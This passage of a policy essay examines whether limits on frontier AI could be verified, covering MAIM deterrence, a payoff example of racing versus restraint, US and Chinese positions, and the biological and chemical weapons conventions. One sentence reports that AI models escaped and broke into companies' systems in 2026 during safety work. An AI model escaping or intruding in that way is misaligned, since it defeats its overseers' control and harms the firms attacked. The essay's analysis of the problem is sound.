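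2. Rivals see a danger to themselves whatever happens next. If the state keeps control of the result, it could dominate them. If it loses control, it endangers everyone.
3. The rivals have the means to intervene. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground.
4. The rivals respond in stages. They start with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and as a last resort strike the data centres with missiles.
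5. The state foresees all this and does not start the recursion.

The name MAIM, short for mutual assured AI malfunction, echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, however, states would disable an AI project before it succeeded rather than retaliate after an attack. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate. They also want data centres to be far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people.

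Deterrence through sabotage is in effect arms control without a treaty. States would use espionage instead of inspections to detect forbidden projects, and sabotage instead of sanctions to stop them. They would need to distinguish a forbidden project from ordinary research just as much as they would under a treaty.

### Would the threat work?

The proposal drew criticism within days. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state would lose about as much by halting its programme as by having rivals destroy it, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would still be useful. A determined government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow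 the research, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it continued anyway, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

Critics also doubt that anyone could say what should trigger a response. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the recursion is the threshold, and that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

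That comparison makes MAIM look more workable than it is. Everyone would notice a power grid failure, but a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell when a laboratory's human researchers had stopped directing its work.

A government might also be unwilling to carry out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a cyberattack would be risky. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. That is partly true, but MAIM would add to them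 by encouraging governments to prepare attacks and announce the conditions for launching them.

Deterrence may also become less effective over time. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence would slow AI progress but not halt it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they regard as dangerously unstable.

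Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would gather more intelligence, keep up with the other, and make its own society and data centres harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one country absolute dominance. His approach would probably be safer than MAIM in a crisis, but it would make a treaty harder to verify, because he recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, and a state that did so would look much like one preparing to cheat.

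Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a possible route to a treaty. Governments rarely volunteer for inspection, but one that expected sabotage might accept inspectors to prove that its data centres were harmless. This is the most persuasive argument for MAIM, and it supports deterrence as preparation for an agreement instead of a substitute for one.

### A small example

The dispute so far has been about whether rivals can be held back. They might also want to hold back, if each could be sure the other would. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what this would depend on.

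Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each of two states. A lead over a restrained rival is worth 5 if the leader's AI stays under control and −10 if it does not. If the probability of losing control is *p*, the lead is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 5 − 15*p*, on average. A government would therefore prefer mutual restraint to a lead if it put *p* above 2/15, or about 13%.

It might still race, because it cannot choose mutual restraint by itself. Suppose that a state that holds back alone gets 0 if its rival keeps control and −10 if the rival loses it, since the disaster would reach everyone. If both race, each gets 1 if control holds and −10 if it fails. With *p* at 20% in every case where someone races, the first state's average results are:

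| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | −2 |
| **State races** | 2 | −1.2 |

A state does better to hold back if its rival holds back, but to race if its rival races, because staying out of the race would not then prevent the disaster. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. In this example, a state should hold back only if it is at least 44% confident that its rival is doing the same. Verification matters because it can provide that confidence.

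The required confidence rises steeply if leaders greatly fear foreign domination. If they consider domination as bad as losing control of AI, holding back alone is worth −10 whatever happens, and they need to be about 90% confident. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that rivals might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid defeat.

Verification can also help when neither side fears disaster very much. At a 5% risk of disaster, a lead is worth 4.25, so each state would like to cheat on an agreement. But if the other side discovered the cheating early enough to join the race on equal terms, the cheater would end up with only 0.45. A 33% chance of being caught that early would remove the incentive to cheat.

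These payoffs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. They also leave out the possibility that a second racer makes an accident more likely by forcing the first to hurry. If joining the race raised the risk from 20% to more than about 27%, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a more general model. Two countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*, but if either accelerates, both lose *c*. If only one accelerates, the cautious country has a probability *x*, less than ½, of coming first. If (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is smaller, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

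In Abraham and colleagues' repeated version of the game, the threat of future retaliation can sustain cooperation, provided that caution is also more beneficial than racing in the meantime. Cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer because fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating. The model assumes that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI and that both judge the risks in the same way, so it does not cover cases where they agree not to build it or where one government thinks the danger is imaginary.

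### What Washington and Beijing seem to want

Official US policy puts speed first. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name. He called military AI a race and told commanders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI's goals match those its makers intended.

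The strategy launched seven projects. One is developing AI agents to manage battles, from planning a campaign to attacking a target. Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth wanted the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would treat barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks".

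The strategy mainly concerns the use of existing models, so it does not prove that Washington would reject a cap on the largest training runs. But a government that saw a 20% chance of disaster would be unlikely to adopt it, and the strategy weakens the testing that might reveal such a danger.

Spending is a poor guide to either country's intentions. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* reports a $5.6 billion, ten-year Army contract with Salesforce, a business software company, which has little to do with dangerous research. Hegseth's strategy relies on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing in AI, and no defence budget includes that money. China publishes no total for military AI, though its 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon".

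Chinese officials seem to take loss of control seriously. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims conflicted with people's and which endangered humanity's survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the starkest warning of existential risk to appear in such an authoritative publication.

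The essay did not call for slowing down, though, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view instead of a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. In the same post, jacquesthibs notes that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wants its next model to train itself fully, and suspects that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues likewise think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

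None of this shows whether either government would accept a limit it could verify. In the example above, a state would race whether it simply wanted to win or wanted mutual restraint but distrusted its rival. Someone would have to make a credible offer of a verifiable limit to find out which motive a state had.

### When adversaries sign

Gray's followers would wait for political relations to improve before making such an offer. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues instead that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, gives rivals the opportunity to limit their weapons. Her cases include agreements between India and Pakistan, between Israel and Egypt, and between the United States and the Soviet Union.

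Vaynman describes two paths to agreement. States that relied on informal understandings become less sure these will last, so they hedge with a formal agreement that needs little monitoring. States that expected the other side to deceive them see a chance that it has changed, so they take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

The United States and China may be on both paths at once. They have a political statement on nuclear launches, and a change of leadership could lead them to turn it into a formal agreement with few checks. On frontier training, each has reason to expect the other to cheat, so an agreement would need strict inspection from the start, and the inspection methods would have to be ready before the political opening came. Vaynman's argument does not resolve the difficulties that *Dual Use Deception* describes, because a new leader would not make military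 AI any easier to recognise.

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, have suggested a way around those difficulties. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that enforced standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to keep military AI recognisable. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from large markets. The cartel would make later limits easier to check, but it would not itself limit military research, and a state with a secret programme would have no reason to mark it.

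### Does agreement need parity?

The same limit affects unequal rivals differently, so Washington and Beijing have opposite reasons to dislike a freeze. Many people conclude that rivals agree only when they are roughly equal.

The missile talks described earlier fit this idea. When the United States proposed a freeze in 1964, it had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so the freeze would have preserved its large lead. By SALT I in 1972, the two countries were roughly level. Parity may therefore explain part of the change that Vaynman and Volpe attribute to the diverging designs of missiles and space rockets.

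But rivals have also signed unequal agreements. The 1922 naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan accepted the ratio for more than a decade, came to resent it, and gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is even more unequal and has lasted much longer. Parity makes agreement easier, and perhaps more durable, but it is not necessary.

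Parity in AI is also hard to judge. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A six-month gap is small while progress is steady, but recursive self-improvement could make it very large. The United States also restricts China's access to advanced chips to stay ahead. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) noted the resulting dilemma, in which Washington would be asking Beijing to help build controls on AI while enforcing other controls aimed at China.

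A state with a decisive lead would have much less reason to agree to limits. It would no longer fear that a rival would match its violations, and that fear sustains most arms control. It might still want a limit if it feared its own AI, but it could slow down without anyone's permission, and it might prefer to impose inspections on others without accepting them itself. The trailing state would have little to offer in return except an end to threats of sabotage. Both governments therefore have more reason to negotiate while neither is sure who will gain such a lead, though the same uncertainty makes it easier for each to believe that it can win a war.

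## What biological weapons control shows

If the United States and China negotiated while neither had a decisive lead in AI, they might have to sign an agreement before anyone could properly verify compliance. Governments took that risk with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its three founding sponsors, violated it on an enormous scale, and the parties have spent more than thirty years trying to add verification measures.

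### What the convention bans

When Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, it conceded that nobody had the technical means to verify one. The following year President Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme, which his advisers thought had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons. The United States therefore had little to lose from a ban and little reason to insist on checks. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975. A party that suspected another of a breach could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

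Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids parties to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The same ban covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use microbes or toxins for hostile purposes.

The wording about types and quantities is a general-purpose criterion, which bans things by their purpose instead of by a fixed list. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that everything relevant is illegal unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose and in a suitable quantity. A vaccine maker may keep a few grams of anthrax bacteria but could not justify keeping tonnes. The rule also covers pathogens that scientists have not yet discovered, so new science does not make it obsolete. However, few microbes or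 machines are illegal in themselves, so an inspector would have to judge why a laboratory had them.

A similar clause could ban AI models that have no peaceful justification, but inspectors would learn nothing from counting copies, because anyone with one copy of a model can make a thousand. The amount of computation used in training would be a better measure.

The Biological Weapons Convention does not list research among the activities it bans. Britain's 1969 draft would have banned research aimed at producing the prohibited weapons, but the final text left this out. Such a ban would have been very hard to apply, since a vaccine and a weapon can both begin with a study of how a microbe infects people. The convention does ban development, but it does not define where research ends and development begins.

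The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed a few weeks later, raised the same question. It banned the development of missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Senate that development began when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing, partly because satellites could not monitor anything earlier. This definition suits an interceptor, which has to be flight-tested before an army can rely on it, but an AI model can be complete and dangerous before it leaves the data centre. A treaty banning the "development" of military AI in Smith's sense would permit most of the work that matters, so the drafters would have to name training explicitly.

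### A defensive experiment

Between 1997 and 2000 the US Central Intelligence Agency ran a project called Clear Vision, which built copies of a Soviet bomblet designed to scatter anthrax. The agency wanted to know how well the bomblet would spread germs, so that the United States could prepare its defences. The copies lacked a fuse, and contractors tested them with harmless substitutes for the germs. The *New York Times* revealed the project in September 2001.

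American officials disagreed about whether the treaty allowed the project to build copies of a bomblet. The part of Article I that covers weapons and equipment does not expressly exempt protective work. Defenders of the project could answer that the copies were designed for a study, not for hostile purposes. But the study's results would also help anyone who wanted to build a better bomblet.

A foreign inspector who found the bomblets could not have told from them alone whether the programme was defensive, because an offensive programme might begin with the same device and the same tests. Better evidence would have included whether the site had machines for filling thousands of bomblets and whether the army had trained anyone to use them. Openness would have helped too, but the United States had not mentioned the project in its annual declarations under the convention.

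### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had germ weapons before it signed the convention in 1972, and greatly expanded its programme afterwards. In 1973 and 1974 it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat did some real medical work, which helped disguise its work on weapons. Together with the army's institutes, it studied anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics.

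Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak in the late 1980s. He described a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in under a year if war had broken out. Other estimates of the workforce are lower, partly because many staff divided their time between civilian and military work, but they all describe a programme with dozens of sites.

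In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police confiscated hospital records. The United States publicly questioned this account in March 1980. Anthrax does infect livestock in the region, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, examined the available evidence and considered the meat explanation plausible.

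Two local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples, which later showed that victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. The team published its findings in 1994, 15 years after the accident, and estimated that the plant had released less than a gram of spores.

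The first detailed account of the wider programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention came into force. Britain and the United States complained privately to Moscow, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for medicine, including chambers for testing explosive devices, but their hosts denied any offensive work. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Alibek left for the United States later that year.

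Western governments had suspected some of these sites for years and could photograph them by satellite, but they lacked reliable evidence of what happened indoors. They obtained it only after an accident, a defection and the collapse of the Soviet state, and a treaty cannot count on such events. Defectors can also lie, as an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball did when he invented the mobile germ laboratories that the United States cited as one reason for invading Iraq in 2003.

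### Declarations, studies and visits

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange annual declarations covering matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added defensive research programmes. The declarations are voluntary in practice, and nobody checks them. CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025) counted 117 declarations for 2025 by 9 December, a record for the sixth year in a row, but still less than two-thirds of the parties had submitted one. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites an earlier count for the same year, in which 74 of 113 governments had restricted access to their declarations.

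A declaration can make an honest state's activities easier to understand, but a state that is cheating can leave out its illegal work. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange of declarations in the late 1980s without admitting that it had an offensive biological weapons programme.

In 1992 and 1993, government experts studied 21 ways to verify the ban, including reading scientific publications, interviewing staff, taking samples and installing permanent instruments. They found none sufficient alone but thought that combinations could help. The six-layer scheme that Baker and colleagues propose for AI relies on the same reasoning.

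Inspections in Iraq soon showed that one of these methods, comparing declarations with trade records, could work. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq denied for four years that it had produced germ weapons. UN inspectors discovered that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria multiply. This was far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents. The same method might expose a hidden AI programme if chip makers' records showed that a country had bought more chips than it had declared. But the inspectors in Iraq needed four years, even though the country's defeat had given them far wider powers than a country would normally accept.

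In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to open sites to one another, beginning with non-military ones. American and British experts went to former Biopreparat plants, and in 1994 Russian experts visited American sites, including two owned by the drug company Pfizer, one of which had been a germ weapons plant in the Second World War. Visitors on both sides saw equipment that could serve a weapons programme and heard peaceful explanations for it that they could not fully test. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. Russia's main army institutes for biology have remained closed to foreign inspectors.

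### The protocol of 2001

Formal negotiations on a verification protocol began in 1995. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, receive occasional visits, and accept an investigation if another party made a serious accusation. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that further changes would not make it acceptable.

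The Bush administration gave three main reasons for rejecting the protocol. It thought the protocol would not catch cheats, who could hide small sites and explain away whatever inspectors found at declared ones. It feared that visits would expose secrets about American defences against germ weapons and drug companies' trade secrets. It also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls on sensitive equipment. Supporters replied that nobody had promised certainty, and that investigators could at least make a suspected state answer questions.

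The first two reasons conflict, because stricter visits would catch more cheating but also reveal more secrets. This trade-off led Vaynman and Volpe to place modern biotechnology in their dead zone. But the nature of the technology does not fully explain the decision. The same administration was also abandoning other international agreements, and several other governments had their own objections to the draft. When the *New York Times* reported on Clear Vision six weeks later, critics had more reason to suspect that Washington was protecting its own defensive projects from scrutiny.

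### The working group of 2022

The parties returned to verification only in December 2022, when their review conference created a working group to strengthen the convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, said it had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock". The group works by consensus, so any party can block the result.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Working Group came close to agreeing on a text at its ninth session, in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had approved 93.5% of the draft, at least provisionally, but that these approvals would lapse if the whole report failed. The remaining text included some of the hardest questions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out export controls, where some states want easier access to biological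 technology and others want to keep the right to refuse it.

The draft only proposes that the 2027 review conference set up a new working group to discuss compliance and verification. In February 2026 delegates agreed on the need for this group but not on what it should consider. Some insisted that verification measures must be legally binding, while others also wanted to examine voluntary ones. The United States wanted to confine verification to the ban itself and the duty to destroy old stocks. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some of them wanted to include the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes.

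Bencini warned in August that the whole process could implode without an agreement. The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Even if they do, the convention, which came into force more than 50 years ago, will have no verification system and no agreement on what one should contain.

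### The proposal to verify with AI

In September 2025 Donald Trump surprised the UN General Assembly by promising to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the proposal "brilliant" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged governments to use the political opening instead of criticizing the proposal's details.

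There were few details to examine. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes what followed. The United States submitted no paper to the working group that December. At a lunchtime event in Geneva, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The annual meeting of the parties was planned for three days but lasted only one because Russia blocked the agenda.

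Some of these uses are sensible. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes a system that would compare declarations with budgets, purchases and scientific papers, and alert a human analyst if, for example, a busy laboratory suddenly stopped publishing. But a system trained on public information would not have access to the restricted declarations, so it would mostly monitor the most open countries. It would miss stockpiles and secret laboratories unless they left traces in the data. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) reports that by March 2026 nobody had used AI tools to support reporting under the convention, and that ideas for AI verification were largely untested.

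Better analysis cannot replace access to laboratories. If the United States and Russia would not open theirs to human inspectors, they are unlikely to give the same information to a computer program, especially one that a rival built.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Biological weapons and military AI are most clearly alike in that both can be developed with civilian equipment. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, notes that officials once considered restricting breweries, because the vessels that ferment beer can also grow bacteria. Data centres pose the same problem, since their chips can train a medical model or a military one. Laboratory staff can also clean their equipment quickly before inspectors arrive, just as a data centre's operator can delete a model.

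Both technologies also depend heavily on knowledge, which leaves few physical traces. In biology, much of this knowledge is practical skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and harmed nobody, partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain. A trained AI model is easier to pass on than a microbiologist's skill, because the file contains much of the expertise that went into it. Theft therefore matters more in AI, and monitoring a country's specialists would be less useful for identifying who could use a dangerous model than who could build one.

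Small sites make biological weapons work hard to detect at every stage. In another American project of the late 1990s, called Bacchus, a team in Nevada built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and grew a harmless relative of anthrax. Because bacteria multiply, a state can keep a tiny sample and produce a large stock when it wants one. Much military AI work could also be hidden in a small building, with frontier training the main exception. Examples include drone software, modified versions of existing models and specialised programs for designing biological agents.

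Defensive research may provide even better cover for weapons development in AI than in biology. An army needs an attacking AI to test whether its networks can withstand an AI attack, and it would train and test that AI in much the same way if it wanted a weapon. The Clear Vision bomblet needed a fuse and a filling to work, but the finished AI might need no added parts, and switching it from defence to attack could take one instruction.

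Honest defensive work can also be dangerous. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the case. The AI models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 also escaped during work meant to improve safety. An exemption for defensive research would therefore need its own safety rules, even if every government using it were sincere.

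Trade secrets have been an obstacle in both fields. Drug companies feared that inspectors would learn about valuable strains and production methods, and AI developers have similar fears about their algorithms and models. But an inspector who counts chips and measures electricity needs to learn much less about a company than one who samples its cultures, so this objection is more serious for inspections of models than for limits on computing.

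### Where the comparison fails

Training frontier AI models leaves a large physical footprint, and the chips it requires are scarcer and easier to count than any input to biological weapons. This is the strongest reason to think a limit on AI could be verified even though the ban on biological weapons has not been.

But a large footprint is not enough on its own. The Soviet programme had one too, and satellite images could show many of its buildings but not what they were for. Purpose determined whether the work was legal, because the convention allows almost any biological work with a peaceful justification. A compute threshold that applied to every developer would avoid this problem. The drafters of the biological ban had no such option, because any cap on fermentation low enough to stop a weapons programme would have crippled medicine and brewing.

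The second, less encouraging difference is that armed forces show no doubts about the value of AI, which the Pentagon is racing to adopt. By 1969 American leaders had come to doubt that germ weapons were worth having. The weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, so states gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Lewis argues that AI may make germ weapons easier to design but does not remove these drawbacks.

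A ban may not restrain a government that does not share the general doubts about a weapon. Soviet leaders thought biological weapons useful enough to build a secret industry to make them, despite having signed the Biological Weapons Convention. If this is the right precedent, an unverified ban on military AI research would restrain mainly governments that already wanted to stop. Fear of losing control of AI might persuade more governments to stop, but each would still have to trust the judgement of the others.

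### A norm worth having, or cover for a cheat?

Supporters of the convention point out that germ weapons did not spread. CBW Events calls this an underlying success and gives the treaty a major part of the credit. No government now openly claims a right to possess these weapons, so one that wants them has to work in secret, without allies or public debate. The norm also gave Britain and the United States grounds to confront Moscow in 1990 and gave Yeltsin a legal standard to return to.

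It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused. The United States gave up germ weapons before the treaty existed, and other states had the same military reasons to avoid them. South Africa and the Soviet Union ran secret programmes while they were parties to the treaty. In recent compliance reports, the US State Department has judged that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes.

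Critics draw the harsher lesson that the convention protected its largest violator, because it let Moscow pose as a sponsor of disarmament while building weapons its rivals had renounced. They are partly right, since the treaty permitted civilian work and gave other parties no right to inspect it, which made Biopreparat's civilian appearance useful. But the Soviet programme predated the treaty, and nothing suggests that Moscow would have given it up without one. The treaty also had little effect on American preparations, because Nixon had already ended the offensive programme and defensive work remained legal.

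An unverified ban also leaves honest states unable to clear themselves. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running germ weapons laboratories and made the first formal complaint to the Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention. The council declined to investigate. Most governments did not believe the charge, but there was no trusted inspectorate whose past visits could have refuted it. A government accused of secretly training a forbidden AI would be in the same position, and its accuser might use the suspicion to justify training one too.

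On balance, the convention was probably worth having, mainly because the Soviet deception turned out to do little harm to the countries it deceived. The Soviet arsenal gave Moscow no decisive advantage over countries with nuclear weapons, and it stayed secret for 14 years without changing the balance of power. A hidden lead in AI, by contrast, might keep growing. A government could reasonably accept an unverified promise about a weapon it did not want, but it would risk far more by accepting a rival's unverified promise about frontier AI.

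## What chemical weapons control shows

The diplomats who wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention knew that the biological weapons treaty provided little means of verification, so they included inspections in theirs. The ingredients of chemical weapons were also ordinary industrial goods, a difficulty that limits on military AI would share. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the treaty in September 2025.

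### A ban on purposes

Under the convention, any toxic chemical or ingredient for one counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. This general-purpose criterion, which the biological treaty also uses, does not depend on a list. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists because waterworks need it, but an air crew that drops a cylinder of chlorine on a village has used a chemical weapon.

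In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Epibatidine is not on the lists either, but the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) responded that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

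The criterion defines what is illegal, but it does little to help inspectors decide where to look, since almost any chemical plant could be making something harmful. The convention relies on lists of chemicals and on quantities to guide inspections.

### Three schedules

The three lists, called schedules, sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A fourth category covers factories that make no listed chemical but have equipment that could make one.

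| Category | Examples | Yearly amount above which a site must declare | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 grams for a research laboratory | 11 |
| Schedule 2: some peaceful uses, modest production | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 49 |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 10 |
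| Other organic chemicals | Many pesticides and ingredients of plastics | 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, otherwise 200 tonnes | 130 |

Almost two-thirds of the inspections in 2025 took place at factories in the last category. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements, so a plant that routinely handles them would be easier to switch to making weapons.

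### One factory, from form to visit

Imagine a factory that makes thiodiglycol for ink manufacturers and produced 40 tonnes last year.

1. The factory reports its output to the national authority, the office that every member state must set up to deal with the OPCW. The limit for this chemical is 1 tonne, and companies that only process or consume it have to report too.
2. The government sends the figures to The Hague, along with national totals for imports and exports of each Schedule 2 chemical, country by country. The OPCW can compare what one country says it sold with what another says it bought.
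3. The factory may now receive inspectors. The limits for declaration are one-tenth of those for inspection, as the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies, explains, so any thiodiglycol plant above 10 tonnes is eligible.
4. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice. The inspectors can stay for up to 96 hours, and government escorts go round with them, partly to protect the company's confidential information.
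5. The inspectors check that the quantities add up. If the factory began the year with 5 tonnes, made 40, sold 38 and lost 1 as waste, 6 tonnes should be in the tanks. If they find only 3, the manager has to explain where the rest went.
6. They look for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals and may take samples.

The American Chemical Society describes a routine inspection as a cooperative event in which the team checks what the factory declared. It is unlikely to expose a government that makes mustard gas somewhere else. But it makes ingredients harder to divert from the declared industry, so a secret programme has to make or buy its own.

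### A tonne for protection

Armies need small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. The convention therefore lets each state hold up to 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and acquire up to 1 tonne a year, for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. A state makes most of this at a single declared facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Governments must give 180 days' notice of a new facility or of changes to an existing one.

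A tonne of nerve agent could still kill many people. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with a few kilograms of impure sarin. But an army preparing for war would want far more than a tonne. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the chemical treaty. The one-tonne limit therefore separates defensive research from preparation for war without anyone having to judge scientists' intentions. The biological treaty has no such limit, which is one reason American officials could disagree about whether a copied bomblet was legal.

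### Inspection by challenge

Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the timetable:

1. The accuser names the site, the rule it suspects the other state of breaking, and the information behind its suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters majority. The accused state cannot refuse.
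2. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. None of them may be a citizen of either country, though the accuser can send an observer.
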